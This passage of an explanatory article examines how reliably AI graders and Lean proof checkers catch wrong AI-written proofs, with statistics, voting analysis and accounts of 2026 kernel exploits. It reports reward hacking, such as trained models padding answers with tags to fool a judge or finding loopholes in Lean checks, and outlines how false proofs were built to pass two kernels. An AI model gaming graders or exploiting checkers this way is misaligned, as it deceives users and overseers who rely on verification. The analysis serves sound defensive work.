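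GPT-5's reported accuracy is 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. The false acceptance rate is 7/48, or 14.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 27%. That interval is calculated as if the 48 proofs were independent trials, but they came from one model and covered only two problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

One of the seven shows how a wrong argument can get through. Problem 5 is to find every *k* for which the sum of the *k*-th powers of the binomial coefficients in row *n* of Pascal's triangle is always divisible by *n* + 1. The answer is every even *k*, and the proof correctly rules out the odd ones. For even *k*, it arranges each object that the sum counts around a polygon with *n* + 1 corners, one of them marked. Rotation sorts these polygons into groups of exactly *n* + 1, so the number of polygons is divisible by *n* + 1. The proof then wrongly claims that polygons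 and objects match one to one. There are *n* + 1 polygons for every object, because the marked corner can be in any position, so the number of polygons is divisible by *n* + 1 whether or not the number of objects is.

The argument must be mistaken, because it never uses the fact that *k* is even. It would work equally well for *k* = 1, where the sum for *n* = 2 is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is not divisible by 3. GPT-5 praised the "clean combinatorial construction" and noted that the conclusion matched the known answer.

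With no right proofs among the 48, the experiment says nothing about the true acceptance rate. Assuming 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.146, or about 6.2, with these effects:

| Base rate | After a pass | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 10% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.1% |

In the middle row, 100 of every 1,000 proofs are right, and 90 of those pass. About 131 of the 900 wrong ones also pass, so 90 of the roughly 221 accepted proofs are right.

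The assumed 90% acceptance rate for right proofs matters little, since raising it to 100% would only bring the ratio to 6.9. The uncertainty about the false acceptance rate matters much more. As that rate rises across its interval from 7% to 27%, the ratio falls from about 12 to 3. With a base rate of 10%, a pass could therefore raise the probability that a proof is right to as much as 58% or as little as 27%.

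### Likelihood ratios for newer graders

The acceptance rates in *AdvancedMathBench* give likelihood ratios for some 2026 models on university-level proofs:

| Grader | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | A pass multiplies the odds by | A rejection multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 | 0.51 |
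| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts most wrong proofs, so a pass from it is weak evidence that a proof is correct. But a rejection cuts the odds that the proof is correct by a factor of ten, so a lenient grader is still useful for discarding proofs.

These ratios are lower than a user would see on ordinary proofs because the researchers removed the easy cases. They had a small model judge each candidate several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. By comparison, *FaithSieve*'s counts for GPT-5.4 on Olympiad proofs give a ratio of 19.

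The wording of the instructions can change the likelihood ratio as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade 204 competition proofs under different prompts, taking the majority of five verdicts. Under one prompt, 46% of the accepted proofs were correct, compared with 94% under another that demanded a rigorous justification of every step. The proofs were the same, so the base rate cancels out and the stricter prompt must have raised the likelihood ratio roughly nineteenfold. It also reduced the share of correct proofs that the model accepted from 99% to 45%.

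*AdvancedMathBench* also provides rough base rates, because it scores models on writing proofs. On problems from doctoral qualifying examinations, GPT-5.5 scored 48.9% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.2%. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a proof from each, the formula gives a 72% chance that GPT-5.5's proof is right and a 6% chance that GPT-OSS-120B's is. Both percentages are approximate, because an automatic grader produced the scores and the ratio comes from a different set of proofs, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much.

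### Choosing a proof because it passed

AI systems often write many proofs and show the user only one that passed. Suppose a system writes 24 proofs of a problem it cannot solve, and each has a 14.6% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

> 1 − (1 − 0.146)²⁴ = 97.7%

If the system can solve the problem, one of its proofs will almost certainly pass, but one is almost as likely to pass if it can't. A passing proof is therefore very weak evidence that the system has solved the problem, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Someone who receives such a proof needs to know how many others the system tried and how the grader judged them. If most attempts failed, that suggests a low base rate of correctness for the one that passed.

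In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model's proofs of the same problem often share a mistake. This makes a false pass somewhat less likely, but when one occurs, several proofs with the same flaw may pass together, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Selection helps when some of the candidates are right. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 256 proofs of problem 2 from the same Olympiad, which was at the limit of what the model could solve. The model compared the proofs in a knockout tournament, then judged each of the 16 best proofs 32 times. This method picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler one never did. If every candidate is wrong, the same procedure can only pick the most persuasive wrong proof.

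### Why extra votes add so little

In the experiment with 48 proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither taking the majority of five verdicts from the same model nor including a reference solution in the prompt solved the problem. If GPT-5's verdicts on a wrong proof were independent, each with a 14.6% chance of acceptance, a majority of five would accept only 2.5% of wrong proofs, and the likelihood ratio would rise from about 6 to about 40.

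Repeated verdicts average out the randomness in a model's judgments, but they don't remove the mistakes the model tends to make every time. Suppose there are 100 wrong proofs, of which 16 are persuasive. If the model accepts each persuasive proof 80% of the time and each of the other 84 proofs 2% of the time, a single verdict per proof accepts 14.5 of the 100 on average. A majority vote of five verdicts accepts 15.1, because it raises the chance of accepting each persuasive proof from 80% to 94%.

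Requiring unanimity makes better use of the votes. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that the model often found the mistake in at least one of its verdicts, even when the majority missed it. The automatic grader in *AdvancedMathBench* accepts a proof only if it judges the proof correct in all eight readings. In the imaginary example, this rule would accept fewer than three of the 100 wrong proofs. But if each reading had an independent 90% chance of accepting a correct proof, only 43% of correct proofs would be accepted. The rule would also still accept a wrong proof if the model missed the mistake in every reading.

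Measured gains from voting are small. Ospanov and colleagues found that, when the graders had a reference solution and marking scheme, a majority vote over 16 attempts improved agreement with experts by 5.5% over a single attempt. They had set the models to vary little between attempts, which partly explains the small gain.

Different models also share errors, presumably because their developers train them in similar ways on similar text. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges, a standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information:

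> effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 of about 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On the items where the nine were all right or all wrong, they were wrong 15% of the time. These judges were labelling text, for example as a contradiction, and the correlation may be different for proofs.

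Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes judges share and choose a voting rule before judging new material. For proofs, there is some evidence that combining different models helps little. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged different models' scores to choose the best of eight proofs, this generally worked no better than using the best single model.

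### Training a prover against a grader

Training repeats the same selection thousands of times. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several proofs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to write more like the ones that scored well. The algorithm reinforces anything that raises the score, whether it is better mathematics or something the grader wrongly rewards. This *selection pressure* can make a false acceptance rate measured before training useless, because the model learns to write the kinds of wrong proof that pass. Raising the score without improving the work is usually called *reward hacking*.

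A grader can be right more often than not without checking a proof's reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a deliberately silly rule for the Open Proof Corpus that rejects any proof about a triangle and accepts the rest only if they contain three hyphens in a row. It was 65% accurate, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with hyphens. A prover trained against this rule would soon learn to add hyphens, whether or not its proofs were correct.

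Real graders may rely on subtler versions of such cues. After the same researchers trained the model Qwen3-30B to grade proofs, 54% of the competition proofs it accepted were correct, up from 23%. On problems with a numerical answer, 63% of the solutions it accepted had the correct answer, up from 60%, a difference within the noise. The researchers suspect that training taught the model to detect missing justifications but did not make it much better at checking the mathematics.

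In two experiments with easier tasks, the reward kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model judged solutions to school word problems. Its scores rose sharply, but the trained model's real accuracy peaked early, and the trained model began filling its answers with brackets and web-page tags that earned undeserved high scores. Penalties that limit how training changes the model prevented the worst of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy levelled off and, with further training, eventually collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Many theorems have no short answer to supply, so doing the same for proofs would require experts to keep providing labels.

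In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on full proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a grader to predict the scores. The grader could earn full reward by giving a wrong proof the right score while inventing the flaw, so they trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws were real. With this check, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

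The prover then learned to write proofs that the grader scored highly. It also had to assess each of its own proofs, and it earned more reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming success. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the grader on new proofs. To label these proofs, they generated many analyses of each one and had the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. A proof received a low score if enough analyses reported confirmed flaws and a full score if none did. The researchers sent the rest to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

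For the hardest contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. They judged five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO fully solved and gave the system 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. For problems it did not fully solve, the system could usually identify the real gaps in its proof.

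These marks are good evidence that the prover had learned mathematics and not just how to score well with its grader. But they cover only 24 contest problems and don't show what share of wrong proofs would pass all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. That comparison deserves much less weight because the judge was their final grader, the end product of the process that had trained the prover.

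In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small prover against GPT-OSS-20B, which marked proofs with a detailed scheme for each problem, and used a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, for the final test. The prover's score rose from 33% to 45% on one Olympiad collection during this training, and from 39.5% to 40% on another. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Gemini's marks were occasionally a little generous, and they differed greatly from the evaluator's on one IMO problem, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation. This is reassuring, though it rests on one person's reading of a sample.

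Formal checking does not remove selection pressure. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model trained against a Lean-based check found loopholes, which the developers then had to close.

### How many wrong proofs a test needs

Suppose a grader has rejected every one of *n* wrong proofs. Its false acceptance rate may still be above zero, because a grader with rate *f* has a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ of producing this perfect record. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *f*, the solution is close to

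> *f* = 3/*n*

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 wrong proofs and no false acceptances. A single false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a grader that checks each step separately found the fatal flaw in all ten wrong proofs and accepted eight of eleven right ones. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% on the rate at which it accepts wrong proofs, and the exact calculation gives 26%. The results are therefore compatible with a likelihood ratio as low as 2.8 for an acceptance. The researchers ran the test three times and got the same verdicts, which shows that the grader is consistent, but the sample still has only ten wrong proofs. The grader rejected one of the right proofs because a condition in the problem,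 read literally, allowed a division by zero that the human expert had ruled out by convention.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a system of AI agents on 18 research projects proposed by mathematicians. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs, and a separate GPT-5.5 checker looked for problems including changes to the problem, invented citations and errors in individual steps. The checker accepted 17 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. This result limits the share of accepted proofs that are wrong to at most about 16%. The researchers call it a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but a false positive rate is the share of wrong proofs that the checker accepts.

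The false acceptance rate depends on how many of the 197 rejected candidates were wrong. If all of them were, the upper bound would be about 1.5%, which is low for research mathematics. But the 214 candidates came from 18 projects and include many attempts at the same problem, often revisions of one another, so they amount to far fewer than 214 independent tests. The result is also better than the team's early experience, when one model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls and subtle errors often got through.

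How low the rate must be depends on the base rate. Suppose a user wants an accepted proof to be 95% likely to be right, and the grader accepts 90% of right proofs:

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest tolerable false acceptance rate | Wrong proofs needed, with none accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 4.7% | about 63 |
| 10% | 171 | 0.53% | about 570 |
| 1% | 1,881 | 0.048% | about 6,270 |

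The last row requires more wrong proofs than the Open Proof Corpus has proofs in total. Those wrong proofs would also have to be representative of the ones the grader will be given, cover many problems, and be new to whoever tuned the grader's prompt. If developers then train a prover against the grader, they need a new sample from the trained prover, because its wrong proofs are no longer the kind the grader was tested on.

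## Running a formal proof check, and how it can fail

A proof assistant's kernel applies fixed rules, so it returns the same result for the same proof every time. It does not make occasional errors of judgment as a grader does, and it accepts an invalid proof only if the software has a fault that the proof triggers. But the user also needs to know that the kernel checked the right theorem, that the proof makes no extra assumptions, and that nobody tampered with the software.

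How much effort a formal proof check takes depends on where the proof came from. Lean's manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes but want a valid proof, from malicious ones, who exploit bugs or try to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category. Even without bad intentions, an AI system trained under selection pressure can produce a misleading proof.

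### Five steps for an untrusted proof

| Step | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write the formal statement in a separate, trusted file | A proof of some other theorem, once the two statements have been compared | A mistake in the statement itself |
| Compile the submitted proof in isolation | Unfinished or invalid steps, bugs in tactics | Gaps in the lemmas it uses, added axioms |
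| List the axioms | `sorry` anywhere in the proof, added axioms | Code that tampers with Lean |
| Run comparator | A changed statement, tampering during compilation | Faults in the kernel or the sandbox |
| Run nanoda as well | Kernel faults that nanoda does not share | Proofs that get past both kernels |

The trusted file is called a *challenge file*. It contains the formal statement with `sorry` where the proof belongs, so for the theorem about odd integers it would be

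```
theorem sum_of_two_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := sorry
```

Someone other than the prover should write the challenge file, or at least read it closely. A submission that replaces ℤ with ℚ, or uses its own definition of `Even`, will then fail the comparison. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Rute (2025) argued for preparing challenge files for well-known open problems, partly because something as simple as contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem can make a proof look believable. Timothy Chow replied that a lemma from a preprint is a harder case than a famous conjecture, because the average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the prose.

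Compiling the proof makes Lean interpret the statement and pass the proof to the kernel. If this succeeds, Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside the theorem. But compiling also runs code. Tactics are *metaprograms* (programs that produce or manipulate Lean code), and a metaprogram can do anything on the computer that the user can. A hostile one could alter the challenge file or the Lean installation, and later checks on that machine would then establish little. An untrusted proof should therefore be compiled on a separate machine or in another isolated environment.

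The blue tick can appear even if a lemma that the theorem depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem ultimately depends on. Most Lean proofs use some or all of three standard axioms: `propext` (logically equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (needed to treat related objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice). The entry `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing, and any other entry is an extra assumption that someone must justify.

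This step would have caught an error in 2025. According to a history of checking failures that Niels Voss posted in Rute's discussion, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a search command that found nothing could insert `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, without giving a warning.

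Listing a proof's axioms with `#print axioms` does not reliably detect deliberate cheating, because the command runs in the same Lean process as the author's metaprograms. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used metaprogramming to build a proof of a contradiction that the command did not flag. The tool lean4checker catches simple tricks of this kind by reading the compiled proofs from disk and rechecking them with the kernel, but it does not check the structure of the files it reads.

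Comparator, which the non-profit behind Lean developed for AI mathematics competitions, is more thorough. According to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, it builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a *sandbox*, which restricts what their code can change on the computer. It exports both as data that cannot run code. It then checks, outside the sandbox, that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. These results hold only if the user has not already compiled the solution in the same environment.

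Comparator still needs human help when a challenge requires an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and prove the answer. A solution could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer and then prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is true. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver fills in a definition.

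Lean's manual describes comparator as necessary only in high-risk settings, such as competitions with large prizes. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the manual also classifies unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. The faults found since July 2026 are a good reason to use the tool more widely.

Nanoda is a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Comparator can run it in addition to the official kernel, so that a proof has to pass both. The user then only needs to assume that at least one of the two kernels is correct.

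### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, both kernels accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explaining what went wrong.

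The fault involved *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is *nested* because trees occur inside another type, the list. To process such a definition, the kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type it generates. If the enclosing type had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter disappeared during the replacement and the kernel failed to check it. An author could therefore hide an expression there that broke the typing rules and use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

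De Moura describes this as a bug in the kernel's implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks such expressions before the kernel receives them. An exploit needed a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the repaired version, acknowledges that Comparator offered no protection. Comparator's last test is to run the official kernel, which contained the bug.

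Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel overlooked, but the week-old version that passed the proof had an unrelated fault. When an expression extracted a field from a data structure, that version did not verify that the expression named the right type of structure, so it wrongly accepted the expression hidden in the disproof. Jeremy Chen had already reported this fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

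On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and filed it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and the patched version, 4.32.2, is dated the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the public vulnerability record, lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10.

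The disproof does not seem to have misled careful readers. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post about the risk of such exploits, reports that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. The post describes the disproof as cheeky publicity for Kumar's company, which uses a formally verified proof checker. The case is therefore strong evidence that an invalid proof can get past two kernels, but weak evidence that one can also get past the people who read it.

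### Other faults found in 2026

Developers fixed several other faults in the same weeks. Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), users of comparator were safe from it because exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The next full release, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), included a dozen changes to make checking sounder or more robust. Only two are marked as fixing faults that affected users of comparator, including the Collatz fault.

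Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes the fixes.

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel constantly tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and chained them together, so whether it accepted a comparison could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. A specially built proof took advantage of this. Nanoda rejected the exploits.
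- **Propositions.** The kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition sometimes returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression as malformed. The wrong result switched off a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- **Memory.** Lean's runtime counts how many references there are to each object in memory, using a 32-bit counter. If an object had too many references, the counter overflowed and the object's memory could be corrupted. With at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and was unaffected.

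The memory fault was outside the kernel's own code, but the kernel needs the runtime, so the runtime is part of the trusted base for every proof the official kernel checks. So is GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Version 4.33.1 also began to require a newer GMP, because older versions have bugs that can occasionally make Lean produce incorrect results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions. A user of comparator also relies on the tool itself, its sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

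Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover faults in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. In *Why is it all in the kernel*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz affair, Lawrence Paulson mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he helped create, and in many other proof assistants.

### A fault outside the kernel

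In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with blue ticks. Anthropic's genuine formalisation takes 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the trick relied on *native evaluation*, not a kernel fault. In native evaluation, Lean compiles a calculation into machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it requires trusting the compiler and parts of Lean's library as well as the kernel.

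The company's researchers found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text string. If the starting position was enormously high, the function as defined in Lean's logic returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore "prove" that the result was empty by using the definition, and that it was not empty by running the compiled code. Together these gave a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and so they could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

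This trick shows up in the axiom list as a fourth axiom, for native evaluation, beside the standard three. In the Trail of Bits example, the axiom has a name generated for that proof, not `Lean.trustCompiler`, the name to look for according to an earlier edition of Lean's manual. Checking every axiom outside the standard three is therefore safer than searching for one name. External checkers cannot verify a proof that uses native evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

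A proof can use native evaluation without cheating. The AI company Harmonic used it in its formal proofs for the 2025 IMO. Kim Morrison reviewed every use by hand and concluded that all were fine, though a little alarming because they triggered internal errors. This review meant that part of a formal proof was again being verified informally.

One of the developers proposed a fix for the memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the developers merged the fix roughly three hours after the report. They took five days to remove the remaining mismatch between the two versions of the function.

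### Why a kernel has no fixed error rate

Graders accept wrong proofs with ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, accepted 38% of the wrong university proofs it graded. By contrast, each kernel exploit described above required an input built to trigger a fault in the kernel. A prover that omits a case or misapplies a theorem is very unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident.

Kernel faults are also easier to repair than faults in a grader. A developer can usually trace a kernel fault to a few lines of code, correct them and add a test for the fault. Anyone who kept an old proof can then recheck it with the corrected kernel. If a grader tends to miss a certain kind of gap, its developers can change the prompt or retrain it, but they then need another set of labelled proofs to see whether the change worked and what else it affected.

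This good record should not, however, be turned into a failure probability, because the figure would apply only to proofs like those already checked, and a system that searches for faults produces proofs of a different kind. Suppose the kernel of early July had rejected all of 3,000 AI-written proofs with ordinary mistakes. By the rule of three, its false acceptance rate on such proofs would be below 0.1%, but the same kernel would have accepted Kumar's disproof every time.

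The formula for updating odds still applies if *f* is the chance that a system that cannot prove the theorem submits something that passes anyway. Suppose *f* is one in 1,000 and genuine proofs always pass. If the system had an even chance of proving a routine lemma, a pass raises the probability that the proof is genuine to 99.9%. If it had only one chance in 1,000 of settling a famous conjecture, a pass raises the probability to 50%, because an exploit was as likely as a proof. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *f*, which rises as models get better at finding faults and falls as developers repair those faults. But the calculation shows why a surprising theorem calls for more checks than a routine one, even when the kernel accepts both.

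Selection pressure could raise *f* further. The post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max, a security and formal-methods specialist, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit. He argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models against Lean, and that models trained by reinforcement learning regularly learn to cheat. He also wonders whether some of the faults OpenAI reported were discovered because a model exploited them during training. No public evidence supports this, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) attributes the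 discoveries to adversarial testing, which suggests that OpenAI was deliberately looking for faults.

### How much independent checkers help

The usual safeguard against kernel faults is to run several independently written checkers, but this protects less against a proof built to pass all of them. If two kernels each missed one invalid proof in 1,000 at random, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. The Collatz disproof shows that this calculation is too optimistic, because its author could deliberately build a proof that both Lean and nanoda accepted. The Lean fault made this easier because it left a place in the proof that the official kernel never checked, where an attacker could put whatever the other checker would wrongly accept.

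De Moura nevertheless concluded that independent checking still worked, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That is fair for the Collatz case, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Users who run a second checker therefore need current versions of both. But three weeks after his account, the fault in the test for propositions weakened his argument, because a single false proof built to exploit Lean's kernel also passed nanoda, and nobody has described a separate nanoda bug behind it. Different programmers can make the same mistake when they implement the same complicated rule, much as different language models make the same mistakes when they grade.

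A third checker would have helped in some of these cases, but not all. Lean4lean is a kernel that Mario Carneiro and others are writing in Lean and trying to prove correct. Its developers had copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types, so it had the Collatz fault too. But Lean's developers believe Lean4lean does not have the fault in the test for propositions. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models instead translates inductive types into simpler forms that are easier to check, and it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the remembered comparisons.

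Lean's kernel now also checks more of its own work, including the rules it generates for each inductive type, which it previously installed without rechecking. None of this rules out undiscovered faults, so anyone who depends on an AI-written proof should keep the exported file and recheck it when new versions of the checkers appear.

People can also examine a suspicious proof after it has passed. Thomas bet against Max mainly because of this, even though he expects more kernel faults and more cheating. Exploits usually need distinctive commands, which a text search may find, and an exploit that gets past the kernel often behaves oddly elsewhere. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The exported proof contains no executable code, so investigators can take it apart safely. Thomas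 is more worried about an exploit inside a very large proof, because people can audit a short Lean file well but language models can produce 100 million lines.

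## Whether the formal version says what the mathematics says

Even when comparator passes a proof, someone still has to check separately whether the formal statement and the formal proof match the written ones. Checking the statement is usually the smaller job, because the statement and its definitions may fill only a few pages. Anyone who also wants to rely on the written proof needs either a formal proof that matches it or a separate review of it.

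### Checking a formal statement

The definitions are the first thing to check, because a familiar name can have an unfamiliar meaning. Functions in Lean have to return something for every input, so the library fills gaps with default values. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong, using the least natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. If a text sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) for this *n* and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, the remark is about a number that does not exist. But a translator may define *n* with Lean's `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and Lean proves the identity without a warning. A reader can find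 the problem by looking up `sInf`, but will miss it if they assume it means "least element".

The next step is to test the statement on special cases. Even formal statements that people have written and validated contain mistakes, and *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from widely used collections. One exercise is to prove that inf *A* = −sup(−*A*), where *A* is a nonempty set of real numbers bounded below, inf means greatest lower bound, sup means least upper bound, and −*A* contains the negatives of *A*'s members. The Lean version omits the minus sign before "sup". Testing *A* = {1} exposes the error, because the left side is then 1 and the right side is −1.

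If a formal statement is false, the proof will fail, so the mistake tends to come to light. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because the prover will succeed. Another problem in the same study is to prove that the minimum of (9*x*² sin² *x* + 4)/(*x* sin *x*) is 12 when *x* lies between 0 and π. The formal version states only that the expression is never below 12, not that it ever reaches 12. Replacing 12 with 11 makes the original claim false but leaves the formal statement true. A quick test for a statement that is too weak is to substitute a wrong answer and see whether the theorem is still provable.

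A tester can also look for a trivial object that meets the formal conditions. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the prize problems, documents a serious case among its known defects. Its statement about the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a theory of forces in four-dimensional space-time, did not tie the objects it mentioned to that theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it. The kernel could have accepted a proof of the statement that established nothing about the real problem.

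After these tests, someone should translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. It is better if the translator, whether a person or a model, has not yet seen the original, which would suggest the expected answer. The translator also needs to unfold the definitions, since translating `sInf` as "the least element" would repeat the mistake the exercise is meant to catch. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a back-translation can itself be unfaithful. A careful reader can deal with that when the statement is ten lines long, but checking the back-translation of a long proof is as hard as the original task.

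The last step is to compare the statement with one that somebody else wrote independently. Lean can check a proof that the two are equivalent, but this is not enough, because any two theorems that have proofs are logically equivalent, even if their subjects are different. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many primes". Both statements are true, so Lean would accept the mistranslation and a proof that the two are equivalent. The comparison therefore has to include the conditions inside the statements. In this example, "*n* is odd exactly when *n* is prime" fails at *n* = 9, which reveals the mismatch. Agreement between two formalisations by the same model is also weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that agreement between repeated votes by one grader is.

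### How well people and models judge formalisations

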